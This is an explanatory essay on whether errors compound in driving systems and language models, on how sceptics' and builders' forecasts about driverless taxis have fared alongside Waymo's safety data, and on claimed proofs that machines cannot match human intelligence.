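The next step was to let the network practise. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), a paper from Waymo, combined imitation of more than 100,000 miles of city driving with reinforcement learning from a simple score. It then sorted test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well on the easy ones, which the recordings covered thoroughly. On the hardest, the combined method failed over 38% less often than imitation alone, but that was still far too often for a car with nobody at the wheel.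 The researchers kept the imitation because it makes a car drive like a person, which a simple safety score would not do.

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts, including crashes, so cars have to do most of it in simulation. The simulation has to be closed-loop, meaning that each action changes what happens next, because the other vehicles in a replayed recording won't react when the simulated car does something new. Compounding errors then show up before the car reaches a street. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) reports that the company's software has driven billions of miles in simulation and nearly 200 million on real roads without a driver. Waymo's newest simulator can start with a real event, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way, and continue it with generated camera and laser images.

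Waymo's current driving system is a large network that its engineers can train as a whole. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the network also produces an explicit description of nearby objects and the layout of the road. Waymo uses that description to check the car's decisions as it drives, to run simulations, and to supply feedback for reinforcement learning and for a "Critic" that evaluates the driving. *ML at Waymo*, a set of slides by Tsui (2026), describes a part that merges the sensor data, a vision-language model for driving, and a part that outputs the car's actions and predictions of what other road users will do. Waymo's cars therefore do not only repeat manoeuvres people made, although that would have been a fair description of pure behaviour cloning.

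Robots that handle objects have needed similar training. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes clothes-folding robots whose remaining failures appeared only in repeated real-world use. The developers trained them on examples of recovery from those failures. The robots then succeeded 99.1% of the time, completing 778 folds across nine types of garment.

### Do errors compound in text?

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has made a parallel argument about language models. A model that writes one token at a time has to build on whatever it has already written. Let *e* be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. For an answer of *n* tokens, a slide reproduced in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* gives:

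*P*(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

Lawsen's point about long puzzle answers rests on the same arithmetic. With *e* = 0.001, the chance of a correct answer is below 1% at 5,000 tokens, and halving *e* only doubles the length at which this happens. LeCun accepts that training can make *e* smaller, but he thinks only a different kind of model can remove the problem.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. The slide states the first assumption, which LeCun called a strong one in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but asks whether the assumptions hold for the systems people run, especially those with a program that checks their work.

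Errors don't have to accumulate if a model can recover from them. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability 0.001 at each token, but once it has gone wrong, it recovers with probability 0.05 at each token. In the long run, it will be on track 0.05/(0.05 + 0.001), or 98%, of the time. A model trained only on flawless text might not learn to recover, just as a network trained only on flawless driving might not learn to steer back. But DeepSeek's R1-Zero checked its own work more often as reinforcement learning went on, and an outside checker makes recovery easier. If Claude had had a one-in-a-million chance of an error in each line of its Riemann proof, and no way to correct one, its chance of getting all 17.4 million lines right would have been about 3 in 100 million.

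A broader test is to measure how long a task models can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times human experts on mostly software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon, as defined in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the human working time of tasks the model is expected to complete on half its attempts. If errors came at a constant rate and any error made the model fail the task, a model with a 50% horizon of *h* would complete a task of length *t* with probability 2^(−*t*/*h*). Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, and the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon.

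As tasks get longer, real models' success rates fall more gradually than this curve predicts. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, for which the formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The measured 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. So success fell from 80% to 50% over an elevenfold increase in task length, where a constant error rate predicts a threefold one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows the same gradual decline in the company's own research work. In October, its agents succeeded at an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 35% of tasks twice as long, where the formula predicts about 21%.

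Human working time is only a rough stand-in for the number of steps a model takes, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks would flatten the curve even if models never recovered from mistakes. The figures rule out a single fixed error rate but don't prove that models correct themselves. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that the mixture explains much of the flattening. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. METR normally runs each task six times. If errors were independent and the odds were even, a model would succeed on all six runs of only one task in 64. Most of GPT-5's failures on these tasks look more like inability than accumulated bad luck.

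The horizon has also grown very quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates, from 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT to 12 hours (margin of error 5 to 66 hours) for Claude Opus 4.6. METR has since added longer tasks for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length is doubling every 3.6 months. LeCun's formula sets no limit on how far the error rate can fall, and if the formula were right, going from 30 seconds to 40 hours would mean that the rate had fallen about 4,800-fold.

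Critics reply that these numbers overstate what the models can do. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that the tasks are all in software, and that much of the recent gain probably comes from tools such as code interpreters and verification. He may well be right about the tools, but a tool that catches mistakes lets a model recover from them, and LeCun's formula leaves out recovery. The objection about reliability is harder to answer. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of four hours on METR's tasks with an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for AI on real work inside OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and they may take up to ten times as long as a specialist.

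Models also do worse when no program can check the result. In METR's latest tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An accumulation of small errors may not be the cause, since designing a good evaluation takes judgment from the first step. But a model has less chance to recover from mistakes in such work, because it gets no failed test or rejected proof to reveal them.

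## Were the people who said driverless cars would never come proved wrong?

Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in 15 American cities, so anyone who said a car would never drive itself through ordinary traffic was wrong. But hardly any well-known sceptic said that. Most said cars would not drive themselves everywhere, or not soon, and these claims have held up better than many forecasts from the people building the cars.

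### What the sceptics said

An anonymous reader of the roboticist Rodney Brooks's blog was one of the few people to say "never" outright. Commenting on Brooks's *AGI Has Been Delayed* in 2019, the reader called a fully autonomous car with no steering wheel "sci-fi and fantasy". Tesla has since launched a taxi without a steering wheel, the Cybercab, in Austin. There may be doubts about its safety, since federal regulators began investigating it a day later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

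The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane are much better known for supposedly ruling out driverless cars. Their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor* used a left turn against oncoming traffic as an example of something people do and computers can't. In a book excerpt published with WBUR's *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?* (2012), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee write that Levy and Murnane asserted that driving in traffic was "not automatable". Memex's *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* reports that Levy and Murnane thought pattern recognition would be beyond computers.

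Their own words were more careful. They wrote that a left turn involves so many factors that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" a driver follows. They said that putting such knowledge into software was enormously difficult "at present", and that computers "cannot easily substitute" for truck drivers. They were claiming that driving would not be automated soon, and that writing out rules was an unpromising way to do it.

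They were largely right about the difficulty of writing rules for driving, since programmers can't write down rules that drivers can't state. Denning makes the same complaint about tacit knowledge. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, traces the difficulty to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell" and gave a driver's skill as an example. But Autor explains that machines can infer such rules from human examples, and driving systems now learn partly in this way.

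John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, came closer to naming a permanent limit. In November 2018 he told a conference that "autonomy always will have some constraints", as quoted in The Auto Channel's *Autonomous cars won't ever be able to drive in all conditions* (2018). He told CNN (2018) that Level 5 was impossible and "sort of not even necessary", because people rarely drive from San Francisco to Santiago, Chile. He also told the conference that driverless cars were "truly here", but the British car magazine Auto Express ran the headline *Autonomous cars will never exist says Waymo boss*.

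Fortune (2017) had reported almost two years before Krafcik spoke that Waymo was aiming at Level 4, so he was not announcing a retreat. His claim was "not everywhere", and so far nobody has refuted it. Tesla's driverless taxis serve only Texas and Florida, and Waymo's northernmost service area is Denver, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). But Krafcik gave no reason why the limits must last forever. Some of what he ruled out goes beyond Level 5, which requires a car to drive only where and when a competent person could. Raj Rajkumar of Carnegie Mellon University was more cautious on a panel for The Wall Street Journal. He said full automation everywhere "may in fact never be possible", or was at least many years away, but that more limited and very useful systems would arrive sooner.

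The philosopher and programmer Erik Larson used driving as evidence against a whole approach to AI in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He warned of rare events that the training data don't cover, and gave the example of a vehicle that rammed a bus while avoiding a pylon. William Dembski, who reviewed the book, made a stronger claim in Mind Matters' *Automated Driving and Other Failures of AI*. He wrote that Level 5 seemed to be getting further out of reach even as machine learning improved, which suggested that the approach was "ill-starred". He also described drivers in Moldova who use eye contact to settle who goes first, and asked how a machine would manage there.

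Level 5 is still out of reach, as Dembski said, but the approach he condemned has since produced Level 4 taxis in a growing number of cities. Engineers kept training the systems on data and added practice in simulation. A few years of slow progress were therefore poor evidence that the method was wrong. Larson's worry about rare events was much better founded, because they cause most of the problems driverless taxis now have.

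### The forecasts from the people building the cars

Cars have driven themselves in demonstrations for decades. Brooks recalls hearing the engineer Ernst Dickmanns announce in 1987 that a vehicle had driven itself at 90 kilometres an hour on the autobahn near Munich. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles over a 150-mile desert route, and the best covered less than eight miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's came first.

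In October 2010, Google announced that its modified Toyotas had driven more than 1,000 miles without human involvement, and more than 140,000 with only minor help from the person behind the wheel. Brynjolfsson and McAfee concluded that the challenge Levy and Murnane described had "largely been met". They were about ten years too early. Waymo, the successor to Google's project, did not offer the public rides with nobody at the wheel until October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix.

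A thousand miles is far too few to show that a car is safe. In the cities where Waymo now compares its cars with human drivers, people have a crash that causes an injury about once every 265,000 miles. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving software until 2022, told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that progress in driving is a "march of nines", in which each further nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work.

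Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, and its developers need to reduce this to one every million. That requires three more nines, which would take nine years if each took three. But a passenger on a ten-mile demonstration ride today would have a 99% chance of seeing nothing go wrong, and could easily conclude that the car was almost finished.

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, made this kind of mistake repeatedly. Brooks recounts that Musk predicted in 2015 that Teslas would have "complete autonomy" by 2017. In 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017. In 2017 he said people would be able to sleep in their cars in about two years, and in 2019 he predicted a million cars that would need no human supervision by 2020. None of this happened on time. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, had hoped driverless cars would be so plentiful by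 2020 that his son would never need a driving licence. In 2019 he still expected tens of thousands of them on the road within five years, but the United States still has fewer than that.

Brooks answered Musk by predicting that on 31 December 2020, no Tesla taxis would be carrying paying members of the public on regular streets without a safety driver, and he was right.

### Where driverless taxis run now

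Waymo opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, as *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported. By mid-November it was operating in 15 American cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 earlier this year, according to *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* (UA.News).

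Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from California Public Utilities Commission data that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, 50% more than a year before. Growth is no longer steady, though, as rides over the whole summer quarter were 3% below the previous quarter.

All of this is Level 4 driving within limited areas. The largest area, around Phoenix, covers a little over 900 square kilometres and has more than 500 cars, according to a Bloomberg breakdown repeated in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). The San Francisco Bay Area has more than 1,200 cars, and Nashville has about 100.

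Waymo has competitors. Tesla had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio. Amazon's Zoox runs smaller services in San Francisco and Las Vegas. In China, Baidu reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week by October 2025, and Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis.

### Are they safer than human drivers?

The best evidence is a comparison of crash rates that Waymo updates every few months. It covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on the same kinds of road in the same counties, excluding freeways. Because some districts are more dangerous than others, it gives more weight to human crash rates in the districts where its cars drive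 most.

Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They were in 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. They were also in 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

The left turn that Levy and Murnane chose is dangerous for human drivers, and Waymo's advantage is among its largest in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 15 such crashes with injuries, while human drivers would have had 404 over the same distance. Its advantage is much smaller in rear-end crashes, where it had 88 with injuries against an expected 169 for human drivers.

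The human rate for injury crashes includes an adjustment for unreported crashes, because federal regulators estimate that people never report 32% of injury crashes to the police. If Waymo made the adjustment by dividing the reported rate by 0.68, the rate without it would be about 2.56 per million miles. Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%, so the result doesn't depend on the adjustment.

Other limits matter more. The human drivers include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so the figures don't show how Waymo would compare with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says the data for that comparison don't exist. The cities in the study get hardly any snow, and the comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Deaths are also too rare to compare. The US has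 a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so even average drivers would have caused only about three deaths over this distance.

Waymo did the analysis itself, but it must report these crashes to the federal government, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation. California's regulator also counts every contact, however minor. According to Hubbard, Waymo reported 201 collisions in the state in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, although its cars drove 18% further. There is much less evidence about Tesla. The company says its driverless taxis have caused no injuries, but that claim means little without the number of miles driven and a comparison group.

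The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do on city streets in mild climates. It doesn't show that they would do so on freeways or in snow.

### Trouble that the crash figures miss

A driverless car can drive badly without hitting anything. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025 but stopped in May 2026, after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

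California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also suspended freeway driving everywhere else. The company says the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so they would not appear in a comparison of injury crashes.

CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists other failures. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles after some passed school buses with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. In May 2026, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. In July, its cars disrupted traffic during San Francisco's fireworks, and Brooks describes jams lasting several hours.

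The most revealing failure involved traffic lights, as did Turing's example of a light showing red and green at once. In December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, but many froze, and they sent so many requests for help that the remote staff could not keep up. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, says Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and workers had to remove about 60 by hand. A human driver who has never seen a dark signal can usually work out what to do by watching the other drivers.

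Some critics deny that the cars drive themselves, mainly because of the remote staff. Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in the summer of 2026, describes three groups of people who support Waymo's taxis. Customer agents talk to passengers, other staff send the car instructions, such as to turn left instead of right, and gig workers close doors that passengers have left open. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in one quarter, or about one every 200 miles.

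This is advice rather than driving, because the car still does its own steering and braking. SAE's definition of Level 4 allows such advice, provided the car can bring itself to a safe stop without help. A car that freezes in the middle of an intersection meets that condition poorly. Stops per mile stayed the same from one quarter to the next, so Waymo currently needs more staff as its fleet grows.

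The business is expensive too. By Hubbard's figures, Waymo's cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of their miles in California in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. GSMinfo puts the retail price of the Jaguars that Waymo converts at $57,000 or more, and says the company has over $350 million in annual revenue but no profit. High costs could keep driverless taxis out of many places for years, but they aren't evidence about whether a machine can drive.

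### Brooks's dated forecasts

Brooks made his forecasts on 1 January 2018, when many companies were promising driverless cars within a few years. In each one, he predicted that something would not happen before a certain year.

| Forecast | No earlier than | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020 |
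| Wider service in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Reached in 2026 |
| Service in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo is in 15 cities |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city with any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a limited area | 2032 | Waymo offers this, with remote assistance |
| Driverless taxis on all streets in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | No service |

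His forecast for ten cities was right, and the one for fifty almost certainly will be, since Waymo would have to more than triple its number of cities in 2027 for it to be wrong. His first forecast was wrong by a few months if the suburbs of Phoenix count as part of the city. He has also been too optimistic at times. He expected some major city to ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, and now thinks that is unlikely.

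The forecast for 2032 is the one that looks badly wrong. Waymo says that in more than ten cities, anyone can use its app to get a ride at any hour within the service area. Brooks could answer that these cars don't count, because people help them remotely and he says he always meant "really driverless". But when he judged his forecast for fifty cities, he agreed to count services with remote helpers, because the world had changed. If he counts them for 2032 too, that forecast has already failed.

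Both sides have changed what they mean by a self-driving car. Musk promised a car that would take its owner across the country while the owner slept, and Urmson imagined that a generation of children would not need to learn to drive. Companies now say they have kept such promises with taxis that stay within part of a city and have staff on call. In 2019, when Waymo allowed only 400 approved people to use its trial in Phoenix, Brooks objected that calling such vehicles taxis "would be redefining what a taxi is".

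Sceptics have moved in the opposite direction, by adding a condition. Brooks's prediction about Tesla set three: no safety driver in the car, paying members of the public who choose their destination, and regular streets shared with human drivers. Waymo now meets all three. Sceptics now also demand that nobody assist the car from a distance. That is a reasonable concern, especially after the power cut in San Francisco, but it was not one of the three conditions. In the same post, Brooks also said that passengers should be able to go anywhere an ordinary taxi would take them, and Waymo still falls short of that.

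### Driving as a lower bound on general intelligence

Brooks also used driving to argue that AGI was far away. He reasoned that a machine with human-level general intelligence ought to be able to drive, so AGI can't arrive before machines can drive. Urmson had said that driverless cars would spread onto the roads "over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks therefore concluded that AGI would take at least that long, and probably much longer, because driving needs only a small part of human intelligence. In a survey of 18 experts whose average guess for AGI was 2099, he had answered 2200, and he later wished he had said 2300.

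The logic is sound if AGI has to include driving. Brooks said explicitly that cars don't need general intelligence, so he avoided the common mistake of taking slow progress on cars as a sign that they would have to wait for AGI. His date is the weak point. One reader quoted an interview in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years and then a gradual spread over 30 to 50. Brooks replied that Urmson plainly meant Level 5 was 30 to 50 years away, but the quotations describe how long it would take for driverless cars to become common, and none of them mention Level 5. The earliest date for AGI should depend on when a machine can first drive, since factories, prices and regulations can delay the spread of cars for decades afterwards.

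Cars reached Level 4 years ago, so that level no longer gives any reason to expect a delay. The bound still holds if the measure is Level 5, because no car can drive everywhere a person can, but it doesn't show how long that will remain true. The same argument implies that anyone with good evidence that AGI will arrive soon has equally good evidence that Level 5 driving will.

Brooks went on to ask what the delay implied about AI as a threat to humanity "any time soon". His argument fails because it assumes that a machine must match people at everything before it can pose such a threat. AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis while driverless taxis still enter construction zones, so machines can far surpass most people at one difficult task before they match an ordinary driver at another. Machines may not be able to do everything a person can do until they can drive as well as one, but they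 could surpass people at mathematics, programming or AI research before then.

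## Has anyone proved that machines can never match human intelligence?

Most sceptics about driverless cars made forecasts, which later events could confirm or refute. A few philosophers and scientists make a stronger claim about general intelligence, that they have proved machines can't match people. If they are right, progress in driving or mathematics is not evidence that machines will eventually do so.

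One example is enough to prove that something is possible, but a proof that it is impossible has to rule out every attempt anyone could make. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, and anyone with the map data could check its length. Researchers needed another fourteen months to show that no shorter trip existed, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, and the whole computation would have taken one computer about 85 years.

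An impossibility proof must define the task and the allowed methods exactly, then show that none of those methods can do the task. Even a correct proof applies to a real machine only if the machine's methods fit that definition.

### A limit that covers every method

A November 2026 result on multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, meets this standard. The school method takes about *n*³ multiplications for two *n*-by-*n* matrices, because each of the *n*² entries in the answer is a sum of *n* products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns then take roughly 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el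 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest exponent that any method can reach or get arbitrarily close to. Over half a century, researchers lowered the best known upper bound on ω to 2.371339. The best known lower bound was 2, since the answer has *n*² entries, and researchers often conjectured that ω was exactly 2, as Alman and Li (2026) note.

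In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, for matrices of complex numbers. In November, *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gave a version of the proof that works over every field, meaning every number system with the usual four operations. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) had already shown in October that no combination of this approach's ingredients can produce a lower exponent. But an unrelated approach might still have reached 2, just as the October approach had overtaken an older one.

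OpenAI's November proof ruled out all the other approaches by showing that ω can't be less than 9/4. Kasanmascheff writes in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the methods it covers are arithmetic circuits, which take the matrix entries as variables and must produce every entry of the product exactly, using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The proof works by contradiction. It starts with a network that sorts a list and looks for repeated items. If ω were below 9/4, someone could use the faster multiplication method to compress many such networks into one, and repeat the compression until the network was smaller than the proof shows it can be. OpenAI has also formalised the result for the exponent in the proof checker Lean.

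The proof covers methods that nobody has invented yet, but not programs that give approximate answers or take advantage of a matrix full of zeros. It is also weak for small matrices. For 4-by-4 matrices, OpenAI's paper gives a minimum of 12 multiplications and divisions (half of *n*^(9/4), rounded up), while the best known method for complex numbers uses 48.

Proofs that cover every method are rare even for very simple tasks. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that the researchers Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed another lower bound in the November paper, which OpenAI hadn't announced. Any circuit of ordinary logic gates that checks a list of *n* items for duplicates needs at least *n*(log *n*)^*a* gates, for some positive constant *a*. For comparable problems, nobody had previously shown that the number of gates must grow even slightly faster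 than the length of the list. If that was so hard to prove about finding duplicates, a claimed proof that machines can never match everything a human mind can do deserves a good deal of suspicion.

### Limits that people only assumed

For decades, computer scientists had relied on two other unproven limits. In the 3SUM problem, a program receives *n* numbers and has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero, as −5, 1 and 4 do. The standard method takes about *n*² steps. In the all-pairs shortest paths problem, a program receives a network, such as a road map with *n* towns, and has to find the shortest distance between every two towns. The standard method takes about *n*³ steps. After many researchers failed to do much better, the field hypothesized that no method could lower either exponent. Researchers then showed that faster methods for many other problems would contradict one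 of these hypotheses, and took this as evidence that those problems were hard too.

Both hypotheses were false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives algorithms that solve 3SUM in about *n*^1.9992 steps and all-pairs shortest paths in about *n*^2.9995. Claude discovered the algorithm that refuted the hypotheses, and the two researchers simplified and extended it. For a million numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent would save only about 1% of the steps, all else being equal, and the algorithm's hidden constants are so large that it is slower in practice. But the hypotheses ruled out any improvement in the exponent, so even a small one refutes them.

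Researchers had proved both limits, but only for restricted kinds of program. One kind can use its input only by testing whether a weighted sum of three of the numbers is positive, negative or zero. Such a program needs on the order of *n*² tests to solve 3SUM. That theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover the new algorithm, which scrambles the numbers into a problem about triangles in a network, then counts the triangles by multiplying matrices. Researchers had already shown in 2019 that the restriction mattered, because about *n*(log *n*)² tests are enough if each test may involve six numbers instead of three.

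Writing down the full product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one takes at least *N*² steps, because the product has *N*² entries. The new algorithm takes fewer steps because 3SUM requires only some of those entries, and it skips the calculations that matter only for the rest. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas before, using a better-known method of multiplying matrices, and failed.

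In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented another fast method for 3SUM, which uses simple subtraction tricks and takes about five pages to explain. The paper also refuted the corresponding hypothesis for sums of five, seven or any larger odd count of numbers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had been unable to improve on the standard methods for sums of four or more numbers, and had suggested a good reason why.

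A third assumed limit, the exponential time hypothesis, is roughly the claim that some problems can only be solved by trying nearly every possible answer. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it about 25 years ago. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved it. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Impagliazzo says he would rather a human had disproved it. Williams, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, felt vindicated.

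Experts therefore underestimated what computers could do on 3SUM and overestimated it on matrix multiplication. Decades of failed attempts were some evidence in each case, but only a proof could settle the matter. Three arguments against human-level machines are supposed to be proofs of this kind.

### Gödel's theorem

The oldest attempt rests on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms with exact rules for deriving statements from them, so a computer could in principle list everything the system proves. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any consistent system *F* that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a statement *G* that amounts to "*F* does not prove this statement". If *F* proved *G*, *F* would be inconsistent. So a consistent *F* doesn't prove *G*, which makes *G* true.

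The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this theorem separates minds from machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the idea in books published in 1989 and 1994. In outline, their argument runs:

1. Suppose a machine can prove exactly the same mathematical statements as a human mathematician.
2. Everything the machine proves then belongs to some formal system *F*.
3. *F* can't prove its own statement *G*.
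4. The mathematician can see that *G* is true.
5. So the mathematician can do something the machine can't, which contradicts the supposition.

The problem is in step 4. Gödel proved that *if F* is consistent, then *G* is true, and *F* can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that *G* is true, the mathematician has to know that *F* is consistent. But by assumption, *F* captures all of her mathematical judgment, including any mistakes in it, and nobody knows that human mathematical judgment is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, but Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that the argument shows at most that if we are machines, we can't work out which machine we are.

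Lucas answered that people are not like inconsistent systems. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including that 1 equals 2, whereas a person who notices a contradiction withdraws something. Penrose similarly treated mathematicians' errors as slips they can correct, and based his argument on what they would accept after careful checking. These answers weaken step 2, though, because a computer can also withdraw a statement when it finds a contradiction. The statements it accepts after all its corrections need not be the output of any one formal system. Turing had already given a shorter reply to the objection from Gödel in 1950. He accepted that every particular machine has such limits, but said that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of them.

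Some people who think present AI is a dead end also reject the Gödelian argument. In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) argues that current neural networks can't become AGI at any size, but disputes the Gödelian argument in an appendix.

Even if the argument were sound, it would show little about what machines can do. For each machine, it produces a particular statement that the machine can't prove, but the machine could still prove thousands of theorems that no person can. Penrose himself concluded that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can imitate, and he allowed that an artificial device might be intelligent if it used the same processes.

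### Learning human behaviour from examples

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes a more recent argument, about how long learning takes. Its abstract claims a formal proof that creating human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning that the computing time required grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could keep up. The abstract concludes that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

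The proof imagines an engineer called Dr Ingenia, who can collect examples of human behaviour under idealised conditions. Each example pairs a situation *s* with what a person did in it. She wants to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the subset that would be human-like in situation *s*, and ε is a small margin. Suppose there are 1,000 possible replies to a remark, ten of which a person might give. A program that picks at random gives a human-like reply 1% of the time, and Dr Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better. Because this target is so easy, a proof that she can't reach it would be impressive.

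Van Rooij and her co-authors compare Dr Ingenia's task with a problem known as Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, someone receives strings of zeros and ones, each labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that either a short, fast program can predict every label or no short program can do noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to say which. If Dr Ingenia had a fast way of learning, she could apply it to some of the strings and test the resulting program on others. If the program beat chance, she would know that a short program can predict the labels. A fast way of learning would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.

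Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. This question, known as P versus NP, was still open in December 2026, according to Eurasia Review. The proof therefore depends on an unproved assumption, though a much safer one than the hypotheses about 3SUM and shortest paths.

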